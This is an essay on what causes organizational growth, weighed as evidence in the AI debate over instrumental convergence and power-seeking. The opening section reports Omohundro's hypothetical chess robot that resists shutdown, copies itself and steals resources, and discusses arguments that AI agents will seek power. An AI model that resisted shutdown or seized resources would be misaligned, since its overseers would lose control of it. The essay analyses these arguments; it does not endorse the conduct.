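# Disentangling means-seeking from other causes of organizational growth

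## Why organizational growth is cited as evidence about AI agents

Organizations of many kinds tend to grow. A ministry employs more people than it did ten years ago, a charity opens offices in new countries, a firm buys its smaller rivals. Economists, political scientists and sociologists have long studied why this happens without settling on one answer. One possible explanation is means-seeking, which is acquiring resources, staff or influence because they help achieve a goal that the organization already has, as they usually do. But organizations can also grow because staff gain from it personally, because a legislature or customers ask for it, or because the organizations that are prone to grow are the ones that last.

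The choice between these explanations matters to anyone judging a budget request, and also to a debate about artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers worry that an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal by taking actions in the world, will gather money, computing power or control over people as a means to its goal, almost whatever that goal is. Several writers in this debate cite firms, states and empires as cases where something similar has already happened. Whether those cases support the worry depends on why the organizations grew.

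### Many goals, the same means

The argument about AI goes back to *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007). Omohundro expected sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design to have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play if it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that. More computing power would improve its play, so it also has a reason to get hold of other machines. Omohundro therefore expected such a robot to resist shutdown, copy itself elsewhere and steal resources, unless its designers took great care. Survival and resources are not part of the robot's goal, but they help it achieve that goal. Omohundro thought the same holds for almost any other goal, since nearly everything an agent might want to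 do takes space, time, matter and energy.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its current name, instrumental convergence. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) began by arguing that more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent values for its own sake. A very capable system could, in principle, care only about counting the grains of sand on one island. He then argued that some of such a system's behavior can be predicted without knowing its final goal, because agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same means, including survival, resources, better reasoning, better technology and protecting their final goals from change.

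The thesis is that certain means would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and that many intelligent agents will therefore pursue those means. The second claim follows from the first only if agents notice that a means is useful and then act on it. Bostrom held that more intelligent agents are more likely to notice. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumed that agents do both so that he could treat the thesis formally. He modelled an agent that always takes the option with the highest expected value for its goals, supposed that those goals are random, and asked which means the agent would more likely than not pursue. He concluded that there is some truth in the claim that power is such a means. But he found that one often cannot rank an agent's options by how much power they bring without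 knowing something about its goals, which limits how much the thesis can predict. It predicts more about agents with a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power.

A useful step is also worth taking only if it compares well with the alternatives. Arbital's explanatory article *Instrumental convergence* gives the example of a traveller who could reach San Francisco with a $20,000 plane ticket, but could also get there with a $400 one. Similarly, a larger staff might help a tax office collect more tax, while a better computer system would help more and cost less. Bostrom also noted that agents without an easy way of acquiring resources may find the effort not worth it, and that a latecomer may find that competitors already hold everything within reach. Organizations are nearly always in one or both of these positions. So even if instrumental convergence is true, it predicts only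 that an organization that acts on its goals will grow where growth is worth the resources it takes.

### How firms and states enter the argument

Most writers on AI risk speak of power where Omohundro and Bostrom spoke of resources and survival. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, observed that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition". This seems right, because Carlsmith uses the word loosely to mean whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives. The usefulness of power is therefore not much in doubt, but whether things with goals actually seek power for that reason still needs evidence.

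Evidence of that sort from AI systems was thin when the argument took shape. Carlsmith's example was a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which two teams of AIs learned to take control of blocks and ramps, although they were rewarded only for hiding and finding. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) judged the theoretical case for power-seeking relatively strong and the empirical evidence weak at the time. Victoria Krakovna, who works on AI alignment at Google DeepMind, gave her personal views in an interview for the review. She found instrumental convergence a very clear argument, and added that "we can observe some of these effects in human systems and corporations".

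AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence* reports that Krakovna's view of AI risk rests roughly 60% on conceptual arguments and 40% on relevant examples, and that she gives a theoretical argument more weight when there are examples alongside it. She named instrumental convergence as one such argument. If corporations are among the examples, a mistake about why they grow would carry over into an estimate of the danger from AI.

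Other appeals to human institutions are looser. In informal discussion, people mention kings and empires, or plants and bacteria that spread until they have used up the available resources. Boing Boing (2017) reported a talk in which the novelist Charles Stross described corporations as "slow AIs", machines people have built to optimize for one kind of growth above any moral consideration. *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, counts both corporations and future superintelligences as "non-human optimizers" but warns against pushing the comparison too far.

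People who doubt the case for AI catastrophe also cite corporations. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* replaces "AI" with "corporation" in the standard argument that AI will end in disaster. The result should be just as convincing, yet few people think that corporations will destroy humanity, so perhaps the original argument proves too much. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes a shorter version of the objection. The longer version says of corporations, "They seek power," which grants what Krakovna and Stross assert. The two camps disagree about how dangerous power-seeking is, but neither establishes that corporations seek power in the relevant sense, as a means to their goals.

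The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers attributed the corporate drive to survive, and the focus on accumulating wealth, to Darwinian selection among corporations. In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (2012), he argued that firms, charities, unions, governments and churches are all intelligent agents by the definition in a leading AI textbook, because they have goals, make plans and use their resources to carry them out. He also argued that a large organization is a distinct agent from even its most powerful member. Apple, for example, was able to fire its founder Steve Jobs in 1985. Both claims support arguing from organizations to AI. But Kuipers pointed out that humans design robots, and that a robot may or may not have a survival drive. He thought the risk of a takeover by intelligent robots very small. Since he saw the same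 wealth-gathering organizations as everyone else and was not alarmed about AI, one should be cautious about treating the observation as support for any particular conclusion.

### The step that does not follow

None of these writers sets out the inference from organizations in full. It seems to run as follows:

1. Organizations have goals.
2. Organizations grow.
3. Growth helps organizations achieve their goals.
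4. Therefore, organizations grow because growth helps them achieve their goals.

The next step in the argument is that AI agents will also have goals, and so will also gather resources to achieve them.

One could dispute each of the three premises. Outsiders often have only a vague idea of a corporation's goals, and those goals may not be coherent. Many firms and agencies shrink or close, and people who cite empires tend to overlook the kingdoms that stayed small. Growth also sometimes interferes with an organization's work. But even if all three premises hold for a particular agency, the conclusion does not follow, because people often acquire a useful thing for reasons unrelated to that use.

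Human curiosity is a good illustration, and Arbital discusses it at some length. Information helps with almost any goal, so an agent that cared only about leaving descendants would collect facts as a means to that end. Humans do collect facts, and doing so presumably did help their ancestors to leave descendants. Yet a person who stays up late reading about volcanoes is not doing it for the sake of descendants. Evolution gave humans a separate appetite for knowledge, and the appetite operates whether or not the knowledge is any use. Bostrom said something similar about wealth. People gather far more of it than their biological needs require, and he put a great deal of this down to social concerns such as status, friends and influence. (There is a converse gap as well: money would serve many of a person's goals, as Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, remarks of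 himself, without that person being willing to rob a bank for it.)

One can sometimes reason backwards from a means to a purpose. Arbital also describes a traveller who lands on a distant planet and finds a huge structure of metal pipes and superconducting cables. The traveller has no idea what the structure is for, but can safely infer that somebody built it for something, because transporting matter and energy efficiently is useful for so many purposes. This inference is good, but it depends on the rival explanation being very poor, since natural processes in rock almost never produce superconducting cables.

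A government agency's growth could have come from ambitious managers, an eager legislature, or the earlier closure of agencies that failed to expand. Each of these readily produces growing agencies, so growth alone is weak evidence for means-seeking over the other causes. Krakovna described a related difficulty with AI systems, where it can be hard to tell whether a system is pursuing a goal or following learned rules of thumb.

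The cause of an organization's growth matters here because organizations and AI agents are supposedly alike in having goals. If an agency grew because of its goal, the likeness gives some reason to expect the same of an AI agent. If it grew because its senior officials wanted promotion, its growth is mainly a fact about officials. Anyone using an organization as evidence therefore has to find out why it grew. An inference that skips this step may still reach a true conclusion, since some organizations may well grow because growth serves their goals, and the theoretical argument for instrumental convergence does not rest on organizations.

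### Four explanations for one library

Suppose that a town library had six employees ten years ago and has fifteen today. Its mission, meaning the goal that an organization exists to achieve, as stated before the growth in question, is to lend books to residents and help them find information. (For an ordinary firm the mission is profit for its owners.)

On the means-seeking explanation, the library's managers hired more staff because a larger staff could serve more readers. If another use of the money had served readers better, they would have chosen it.

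Another explanation is private payoff, meaning what managers or staff personally gain from growth, such as pay, promotion, status or security. The head librarian may ask for new posts because her salary depends on how many people she supervises. The economist William Niskanen built a well-known model of government around officials who seek larger budgets.

Political demand causes growth when legislators, voters or member states ask for it. The town council may have wanted Sunday opening and a homework club, and funded both without prompting from the library. For a firm, the equivalent is demand from customers and investors.

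Finally, selection is a change in a population that occurs because some members survive or expand more than others, even if no member changes its behaviour. If the county once had thirty libraries and closed those that stayed small, most of the remaining libraries will have grown, even though no librarian has become keener on expansion.

Several of these explanations can be true at once. A single new post could serve readers, raise the head librarian's salary and please the council, so in practice the question is often how much each explanation contributed. A reader who knows what each explanation predicts, and what researchers found when they tested those predictions, can judge whether a particular organization's growth is a case of means-seeking and therefore whether it counts as evidence about AI agents. The reader can also ask the same question about AI agents themselves, since they too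 may acquire resources for more than one reason.

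## Four explanations of growth and what each predicts

### Budget, staff, tasks, assets and freedom of decision

The town library grew from six employees to fifteen, but one could also measure its growth by its budget, the number of tasks it performs, the assets it owns, or its freedom of decision, meaning how much its managers can settle without asking anyone else. These measures often increase together, since more tasks usually take more staff and more staff cost more money. But one can increase without the others, and then anyone who asks why an organization grew has to specify which measure they mean.

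The United States federal government is a recent example. *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), by GAO, which audits the government for Congress, reports that the civilian staff of 22 major agencies fell from about 2.27 million in December 2024 to 2.01 million in January 2026, or 11.3%. Every agency lost staff, from 0.9% at Homeland Security to 45.6% at Education. But federal outlays rose by 6% to a record $7.40 trillion in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, according to Reuters' *US fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to $1.99 trillion* (2026). The main reason given in the Cato Institute's *DOGE cut jobs, not spending. Here's why* (2025), on the administration's job cuts, is that most of the money passes through entitlement programs, and only Congress can change what those programs pay out.

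Payroll can rise even as headcount falls. KSL's *Federal workforce drops to lowest level in at least a decade* reports that the government had spent 3% more on salaries since President Trump's return to office than in the same period under President Biden. Part of the reason may be that many employees who agreed to resign first spent months on paid leave.

The gap is wider over a longer period. In *The number of federal employees is down*, the public administration scholar Don Kettl (2026) found about as many federal employees at the start of Trump's second term as under Reagan in the 1980s, but the number of employees per million dollars of spending was 17% of its 1960 level. The federal government therefore grew a great deal over those four decades if measured by spending, but hardly at all if measured by staff.

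Freedom of decision is also different from size. In *The Rise of the Bureaucratic State*, the political scientist James Q. Wilson thought the usual emphasis on size was misleading. The Post Office was by far the largest part of the early federal government, yet Wilson described its problem as impotence, because Congress and local interests stopped it from reorganizing itself. The Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887, had broad powers over the railroads. It had to make binding choices between groups that wanted higher rates and groups that wanted lower ones, without a clear standard for choosing.

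Some organizations have even given up money to gain freedom. In a review of Wilson's later book *Bureaucracy*, the blogger davekasten lists several of its cases, including armed services that accepted lower budgets in return for less oversight by the Pentagon. These services gained freedom to make decisions even as their budgets shrank. davekasten concludes from these cases that bureaucracies don't really want to accumulate power and would rather keep doing what they already do. Wilson chose the cases to make a point, so they show that some organizations trade money for freedom but not how often they do.

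The choice of measure can thus favor one explanation before anyone has tested it. Spending tends to make political demand look strong, because legislatures fix so much of it by law. Wilson notes that the American military budget kept rising in years when personnel numbers fell, largely because Congress had voted for more or less automatic pay increases, so the rise was not a sign of ambitious generals. Staff numbers suit the private payoff explanation better, since managers' pay and standing often depend on them, although a senior official might prefer a small policy unit close to the minister to a large office full of clerks. Counting tasks also favors political demand, because tasks usually come from a legislature. Large reserves of assets could suggest either prudence on behalf of the mission or a comfortable cushion for the staff. Freedom of decision is probably closest to what writers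 on AI mean by power, but it is also the hardest to measure.

It is therefore best to choose a measure before looking for causes, preferably one that the organization's managers can influence, and then to check whether a second measure leads to the same conclusion. Headcounts need particular care. GAO's figures leave out contractors, so an agency that replaced employees with contractors would appear to shrink while doing the same work.

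### A model with two motives

Suppose that the measure is the budget, and that an official can choose how large it should be. The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. The official picks a budget B, in millions of dollars, to make this quantity as large as possible:

2(m + p)√B − B

Here m is the weight the official puts on the mission and p is the weight on private payoffs. The square root makes returns diminish, so four times the budget brings only twice the benefit. The final −B represents the downsides of a larger budget, including the effort of obtaining the money and the other uses it could have had.

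Adding one more unit to the budget brings a benefit of about (m + p)/√B and costs 1. The two are equal when √B = m + p, so the official's best budget is (m + p)². If m + p is 10, the official chooses 100. Raising the budget from 81 to 100 adds 20 to the benefit and costs 19, while raising it from 100 to 121 adds another 20 but costs 21.

Suppose the official at agency A cares only about the mission, the one at agency B cares mostly about the mission, and the one at agency C cares mostly about private payoffs.

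| Agency | m, p | Budget chosen | Budget if the mission ends (m = 0) | Budget if private payoffs stop (p = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| B | 8, 2 | 100 | 4 | 64 |
| C | 2, 8 | 100 | 64 | 4 |

All three choose 100. The size of the budget depends only on the sum of m and p, so no amount of precision in measuring it would reveal how the sum divides. The same is true of growth, if all three agencies started from the same smaller budget. But a change in one cause separates them at once. When the mission ends, A closes, B nearly closes and C keeps almost two thirds of its money. When private payoffs stop, A carries on as before and C nearly disappears. (For B, the 64 that the mission supports alone and the 4 that payoffs support alone do not add up to 100, because in this model the two causes reinforce each other.)

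The model also shows that the cause of an agency's size can differ from the cause of its growth. Suppose agency B began with m = 8 and p = 0, giving it a budget of 64. A new pay scheme then rewarded its official for running a larger agency, which raised p to 2 and the budget to 100. Private payoff explains all the growth, although the mission still explains most of the budget. An investigator who saw only the budget fall from 100 to 4 when the mission ended might wrongly conclude that the agency had grown for the sake of its mission. Ending the pay scheme instead would return the budget to 64, showing that the scheme caused the growth.

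Officials rarely choose their own budgets, however. A sponsor, such as a legislature, grants them. Suppose the sponsor will pay no more than 60. All three officials would like 100, so all three take 60. The ceiling makes some of the tests misleading. If private payoffs stop, A stays at 60, but so does B, because its official would still like 64. An investigator would wrongly conclude that private payoffs had no influence on B. If the mission ends, C stays at 60, as though its official had never cared about the mission. If the sponsor raises the ceiling to 80, all three agencies grow by 20 at the same time.

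Niskanen's theory attributes growth to officials who seek larger budgets, but whether they get them depends on what the legislature will accept. Miller and Moe modelled the bargaining between a bureau and a legislature in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*. They concluded that officials who maximize their budgets need not produce an oversized government, and that the central determinants of growth lie with the legislature. So even if officials are entirely selfish, their motives may not be why the agency grew.

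A test of this kind also requires one cause to change while the others stay the same, which seldom happens. Wilson reports that the US Army shrank from over eight million men to about half a million after the Second World War. The Army's main task had ended, so this looks like what happened to agency A. But the politicians who set its budget had also stopped wanting a large army, and Wilson credits them with the decision. The episode is evidence against the idea that the Army's officers could keep it large for their own benefit, but it doesn't show whether they would have reduced it themselves.

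### Discriminating evidence

An investigator can't look up the values of m and p for a real agency, so they have to ask how probable an observation would be if each explanation were true. Discriminating evidence is much more probable under one explanation than under its rivals. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation under one explanation divided by its probability under another.

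In a hypothetical case, a government set up an agency to eradicate a cattle disease, and five years after the disease disappeared, the agency still has most of its budget. If this would happen 60% of the time when an agency had grown because of private payoffs, and 10% of the time when it had grown as a means to its mission, the likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.1, or 6, in favor of private payoff. An investigator who previously thought means-seeking three times as likely as private payoff started with odds of 1 to 3 for private payoff. Multiplying by 6 gives 6 to 3, so private payoff is now twice as likely as means-seeking.

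By comparison, the agency's growth alone is weak evidence. If growth had a probability of 0.8 under private payoff and 0.7 under means-seeking, the ratio would be about 1.1, and the investigator's opinion should hardly change.

The answer depends on the probabilities used. An agency devoted to its mission might quite often find a second disease that its founding law also covered, and might keep its budget 30% of the time. The ratio would then fall to 2, and means-seeking would remain somewhat more likely than private payoff. Ideally, the probabilities would come from the record of similar agencies. Otherwise, one can try a range of guesses to see whether the conclusion holds.

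A likelihood ratio also compares only two explanations at a time. Legislators might have kept the cattle agency open because it employed people in their districts. If the observation had a probability of 0.5 under political demand, the likelihood ratio of private payoff to political demand would be 1.2. The observation would then barely help us choose between these two explanations, even though it is strong evidence against means-seeking.

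### Six observations

The table below shows what we would expect to see if each explanation alone accounted for an organization's growth. A windfall is money that an organization receives without any change in its opportunities or tasks, such as an unexpected bequest to a charity.

| Observation | Means-seeking | Private payoff | Political demand | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mission ends | Managers wind the organization down | Managers resist cuts and look for a new mission | Size follows whatever the sponsor still wants | Organizations with no other work close, and those that already had some remain |
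| Pay no longer depends on size | No change | Growth slows or stops | No change | No change at first |
| The sponsor changes its mind and wants less | Managers defend what the mission needs and give up the rest | Managers defend posts and budgets, whatever these achieve | The organization shrinks | Organizations that rely on this sponsor shrink or close, and others carry on |
| A windfall arrives | Managers spend it only where it helps the mission | Managers spend it on staff, comforts or expansion | No lasting growth unless the sponsor asks for more | Recipients last longer but behave as before |
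| Another body could do the work more cheaply | Managers hand the work over | Managers hold on to the work | The outcome depends on whether the sponsor wants the service or the jobs | Managers carry on as before, and the cheaper body may gradually displace them |
| Weak organizations close | Survivors take on extra work only where it serves their mission | Survivors compete for the vacant posts and budgets | Survivors grow as users move to them | Average size rises even if no survivor grows, provided that the closed ones were small |

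These predictions are tendencies, and some need a good deal of interpretation. Ending the link between managers' pay and size removes only one private benefit of growth. A manager who enjoys the status of a large department will still want one. If growth continues after such a reform, that is evidence against pay as the cause, but much weaker evidence against private benefit in general.

A sponsor's change of mind is informative mainly when the organization can choose how to respond. If a legislature halves a budget and the agency halves its staff, the result is consistent with all four explanations. Managers' choices about what to protect are more revealing. A library that closes its staff reading group but keeps its opening hours behaves as means-seeking predicts.

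Windfalls pose a similar problem. An agency that has always been short of money will spend a windfall quickly even if its managers care only about the mission, because it can finally buy useful things it could never afford. Here too the investigator has to look at what the money bought.

When another body could do the work more cheaply, handing it over would serve the mission but shrink the organization, so the organization's choice is useful evidence of its motive. davekasten reports a case close to this from Wilson's book, in which the US Department of Agriculture tried to give away responsibility for food stamps, which made up two thirds of its budget. Officials who wanted the largest possible budget would be very unlikely to do this. The offer is weaker evidence that the department was serving its mission, because staff may also have a private motive to give up work they dislike. The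 Social Security Administration, for example, disliked having to judge who was disabled enough for a benefit after years of simply paying pensions on time.

Political demand and means-seeking both predict most of the Post Office's early growth. Federal civilian employment rose from 4,837 in 1816 to 36,672 in 1861, and Wilson attributes 86% of the increase to the postal service, which he says grew to meet public demand as population and commerce expanded. But delivering mail was also the Post Office's mission, and more clerks delivered more mail, so most of this growth is about as probable under means-seeking as under political demand. Wilson also notes that uneconomic offices stayed open in small communities with influential congressmen. Such offices are quite probable under political demand. Under means-seeking, they are improbable if the mission is to deliver the mail at reasonable cost,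 but probable if it includes an office within reach of every citizen. One has to decide what the mission was before looking at the offices, because otherwise almost any growth can be made to fit it.

Farm payments are a clearer case. Wilson reports that the number of American farms fell from about 5.6 million to under three million between 1950 and 1970, while government payments to farmers rose from $283 million to $3.2 billion. Other things equal, an agency that existed to serve farmers would need less money as their number fell. Wilson's explanation, that organized beneficiaries pressed Congress for more, fits better.

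Selection is the only one of the four explanations that researchers can't observe in a single organization, such as one surviving library. They also need records of the organizations that closed, and those records often no longer exist.

### Firms

Part of the question is easier for an ordinary firm because its mission is profit. Growth is means-seeking if it raises profit and must have another cause if it lowers profit.

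Suppose, as in the earlier formula, that a firm's profit is 20√B − B, where B is now the capital it employs. With capital of 64, the firm makes 96. Expanding to 100 raises profit to 100, so a manager who cares only about profit will expand to that point and stop. A manager who also gains personally from size, with p = 2, will continue to 144, where profit has fallen back to 96. Only the expansion from 64 to 100 is means-seeking. Someone who compared only the start and the end would find profit unchanged and miss both the useful growth and the wasteful growth. One should therefore examine each expansion separately where the accounts allow it.

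The relevant profit is the profit managers could reasonably expect when they decided to expand. Firms make honest mistakes, and some expansions lose money for years before becoming profitable, so a single bad acquisition is poor evidence that managers benefited privately. A pattern of bad investments under particular conditions is better evidence. The Journalist's Resource summarizes a study of how investment varies over a chief executive's time in office. The more directors the chief executive had appointed, the more the firm invested and the worse the investments were. Honest mistakes should not depend in this way on who picked the board. The study attributes the pattern to both empire-building and an unwillingness to change past investment decisions. That unwillingness is not a desire for size, although it too keeps a firm larger than its owners should want.

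Customer demand and means-seeking together explain a business's growth, whereas political demand competes with means-seeking as an explanation of an agency's growth. When customers queue outside a bakery, their demand makes a second shop profitable, and the owner opens it to earn that profit. Demand from investors can be a separate cause. If investors reward rising sales regardless of profit, managers may expand to satisfy them even at a loss.

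We still cannot infer managers' motives from profit figures alone. In *Empire-Builders and Shirkers*, Aggarwal and Samwick (2003) modeled a manager whose contract rewards good performance. They showed that the relationship between these incentives and firm performance is not enough on its own to establish whether managers benefit privately from investment. They therefore jointly estimated the relationships among incentives, performance and investment.

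## Testing for selection among organizations

An investigator should check for selection before asking about managers' motives, such as whether they wanted status or wanted to serve the public better, because the average size of a group of organizations can rise even if none of them has grown. Suppose four agencies have 50, 100, 150 and 300 employees, for a mean of 150. If the smallest closes and the other three stay the same size, the mean rises by 22%, to 183, although no manager has hired anyone.

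The total is a useful check here, since it fell from 600 to 550. Closures can raise an average but not a total.

Survivorship bias is the error of treating the surviving members of a group as typical of the whole group when the ones that disappeared were different. It distorts proportions as well as averages. Suppose ten of the county's thirty libraries grew, and the county then closed fifteen of the twenty that did not. Someone who visits the remaining fifteen will find that ten of them, or two thirds, have grown, compared with one third of the original thirty.

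### When fast growers take over

Selection can also operate when no organization closes. Suppose two organizations start with 100 employees each, and one never grows while the other grows by 10% a year. Together they grow by 5% in the first year. After 20 years the growing organization has 673 employees, or 87% of the total, and the combined growth rate has risen to 8.7%, even though neither organization has changed its behavior. Someone who saw only the combined figures might look for a new pay scheme or a more generous legislature to explain the rise.

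The result depends on the fast grower keeping up its rate for two decades. If it had stopped after five years, it would have reached 161 employees and 62% of the total, and the combined growth rate would have dropped to zero. So this kind of selection matters most where differences in growth rates last.

### Splitting a change in an average

The general method is to divide the change in an average into a part that happens within organizations and a part that comes from changes in which organizations remain, or in how much of the total each one makes up. A common tool for this is the Price equation, which George Price devised for evolutionary biology. *The Price equation program* (2018) gives a form that suits organizations:

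Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here z is the characteristic of interest, such as size, and Δz̄ is the change in its average. An organization's fitness, w, is the number of successors it leaves divided by the average number for the group. An organization that survives counts as its own single successor. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if organizations with a high z tend to have a high w. E is the average over the original members. The covariance therefore measures selection, and the E term measures change within organizations.

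For the four agencies, w is 0 for the one that closed and 4/3 for each of the others, because the agencies left an average of 3/4 of a successor each. The covariance is the average of w times z (183.3) minus the product of their averages (150). The result, 33.3, equals the entire rise. For the two organizations that started at 100, z is the growth rate, each organization is weighted by its size, and w is its growth factor relative to the group's. The covariance is 3.7 percentage points, which also equals the entire rise.

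Economists have used the equation to model the evolution of firms, as *The generalized Price equation* (2020) notes. But new firms have no earlier size to compare with, so decompositions for industries usually have a separate term for them. Suppose that after the smallest of the four agencies closes, the three survivors each grow by 10% and a new agency opens with 60 employees. The mean goes from 150 to 166, for the following reasons:

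| Source of the change | Effect on the mean |
|---|---|
| The smallest agency closes | +33 |
| The three survivors grow | +18 |
| A small new agency opens | −35 |
| All together | +16 |

The rise of 16 is close to the 18 that growth within agencies contributed only because the effects of the closure and the opening nearly cancelled out. When small organizations open as fast as they close, selection by size may leave the average roughly unchanged.

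The split is arithmetic and does not by itself establish causes. Size and survival could covary positively because small organizations are also new, and new ones are fragile for other reasons. The remaining term also combines different causes, including means-seeking, private payoff and political demand. *Quantifying the selective, stochastic, and complementary drivers of the institutional evolution* (2022) uses the Price equation to study the rules of online communities, and calls everything outside the covariance "stochastic forces". That label would be misleading for organizations, because the term includes deliberate actions by managers, legislators and customers.

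### How often government agencies close

Selection can hardly matter among government agencies if they almost never close, as many political scientists used to think. The best-known evidence was Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), which compared the US federal agencies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, reports that only 27 of Kaufman's 421 agencies, about 6%, had closed. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, put the closure rate at 15%, which is the rate among agencies that existed in 1923. The 15% figure is better because an agency that entered the study by existing in 1973 could not have closed by then.

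Lewis instead listed the agencies that the federal government created between 1946 and 1997. Of these 426 agencies, 251 had closed by the end of 1997. (Lewis's article calls this 62%, but The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, a summary of it, gives 59%, which is what the division comes to.)

Much of the gap between 15% and 59% probably comes from differences in which agencies each author's method could detect. Kaufman compared 1923 with 1973, so he missed any agency that opened and closed between those years. Boin and colleagues traced 63 organizations from President Roosevelt's first term and found that 54% lasted no more than 12 years, and Kaufman's comparison would miss all of these. Only 16 of the 63 still existed in 2007. Kaufman acknowledged that his selection leaned heavily towards continuity. He also left out agencies outside the executive departments, which may be less durable.

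The economist Anthony Downs claimed that the older a bureau is, the less likely it is to die. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, tested this claim on Lewis's agencies and found that the risk of closure first rises and then falls, peaking about five years after an agency starts work. Their explanation is that politicians need time to learn whether a new agency is failing, and hesitate to close it because closure is costly and hard to reverse. Many of the agencies that Kaufman found in 1923 must already have passed the age of highest risk.

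Part of the gap may also come from how the studies define closure. Lewis counted an agency as closed if it changed its name, location and functions all at once, even if its staff carried on. Boin and colleagues counted mergers as closures. Closing an agency often leaves most of its work in place. When Congress ended the National Biological Service, for instance, most of its staff moved to the United States Geological Survey.

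Such transfers complicate the arithmetic. If the 50 employees of the closed agency in the earlier example had joined the agency with 100, the three remaining agencies would have 150, 150 and 300. The closure would still add 33 to the mean, and growth within agencies would add 17, although the total would remain 600. It would probably be a mistake to ask why the receiving agency's managers had wanted 50 more people.

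### Which agencies close

Even when many agencies close, selection raises their average size only if small agencies are more likely to close, and growth-prone agencies become the majority only if they survive at least as well as the others. The evidence that large agencies are safer is weak. Lewis measured size by whether an agency had its own line in the federal budget, and estimated that agencies with a line were about 13% less likely to close in a given year, but the difference was not statistically significant in the main models. Using agencies' initial budgets instead led to the same conclusion. A budget line is a very crude indicator of size, and many agencies had no separate budget figure. Lewis also left out offices too small to be listed in the government's official manual, where an effect of size would be most likely to appear.

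Politics mattered much more. An agency's risk of closure was about 67% higher when the president was from a different party than the president in office when the agency began. The risk was about twice as high when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency. Agencies created by an act of Congress were about half as likely to close as those created by executive decision. None of these factors obviously favors agencies that seek to grow.

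Growth can even endanger an organization. Carpenter and Lewis describe the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science. Many Republicans resented its move into subjects such as health care, which they thought lay outside its charter. Their resentment did the office no harm while Democrats controlled Congress, but Republicans closed it after winning control in 1994. This is only one case, but it shows that one cannot assume growth-prone agencies last longer.

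There is better evidence that selection favors organizations that are free to make their own decisions. *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004) examines whether the agencies most insulated from presidents are the ones that persist, because presidents would then gradually lose control of the executive branch. Lewis's work suggests that insulated agencies, such as those whose heads serve fixed terms, do tend to last longer. The average agency could therefore become more independent over the years even if no agency sought or gained independence, and a researcher who measured growth by independence might mistake this for a drive for power.

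Boin and colleagues found a more complicated pattern among the New Deal organizations. Being outside the existing bureaucracy raised the risk of closure at first and lowered it only after about five and a half years. Having a board or commission at the top had a similar effect, but the change came after about six and a half years. These turning points are uncertain because the study covered only 63 organizations, all from one unusual period. Still, they suggest that whether selection favors a feature may depend on the organization's age.

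### Firms

Selection among firms works differently, because a firm that can't cover its costs will eventually close, regardless of what politicians think of it. *How organizations adapt* (2017), a post on the blog Understanding Society, points out that markets are a poor selection mechanism for government agencies and non-profits.

Much of the research on firm size starts from Gibrat's law, which holds that a firm's growth rate does not depend on its size. If the law is true, chance alone will produce some very large firms. For example, if 1,000 firms of equal size each tossed a coin every year, growing by 20% on heads and shrinking by 20% on tails, about one of them would get heads ten years in a row and grow to about six times its original size. Observers would probably attribute its growth to something other than luck.

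Santarelli, Klomp and Thurik surveyed about 60 studies in *Gibrat's Law* and concluded that the law is neither generally valid nor systematically false. It holds best among large firms and in some service industries. Elsewhere, studies usually find that smaller firms are more likely to close, but that those that survive grow faster in proportion to their size than larger firms do.

Small firms' higher closure rate can cancel out the faster growth of those that survive. Suppose that 10% of small firms close in a year and the rest grow by 15%, while 2% of large firms close and the rest grow by 5.6%. A small firm's expected size after a year is then 0.9 × 1.15, or 1.035 times its starting size, and a large firm's is 0.98 × 1.056, which is also about 1.035. A researcher with data only on survivors would report that small firms grow almost three times as fast. Santarelli and colleagues describe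 a study by Fariñas and Moreno of 1,971 Spanish manufacturers in which something like this seems to have happened. Larger firms failed less often, but the ones that survived grew more slowly, and overall there was no significant relationship between size and expected growth.

Gibrat's law can still fail when closed firms are included. Edwin Mansfield studied three American industries and rejected the law in seven of ten cases when he included firms that had closed, but in four of ten when he compared only survivors. Survivorship bias also doesn't explain all of the faster growth of small firms. David Evans corrected for it in a study of 42,339 American manufacturers and still found that larger firms grew more slowly. About a third of the young firms in that study had dissolved within four years, compared with about 15% of the old ones.

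The closure of small firms raises the average size of those that remain. There is less support for the idea that fast growers take over, because a firm whose growth slows as it gets bigger will not dominate its industry as the 10% grower did.

Many studies of what markets select for measured a producer's efficiency by the value of its output, which depends on its prices as well as on how much it makes. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, studied industries with separate data on quantities and prices. Producers that made more from the same inputs tended to charge less, so the value of their output understated their efficiency. Earlier work had therefore confused the effect of efficiency on survival with that of demand, and had understated both. A producer can survive because it is efficient or because customers will pay well for what it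 sells, neither of which is the same as being large or wanting to grow.

Since profit is an ordinary firm's mission, selection can also make growth look like means-seeking when it was not. Suppose 100 owners each open a second branch on a whim. Half the branches are profitable, and the other 50 firms go bankrupt. Every surviving firm will have expanded profitably, and their accounts will look like those of careful owners who expanded to earn more. Only the bankrupt firms' records would show that the owners had been guessing. A test for means-seeking among firms therefore has to include the firms whose expansion failed.

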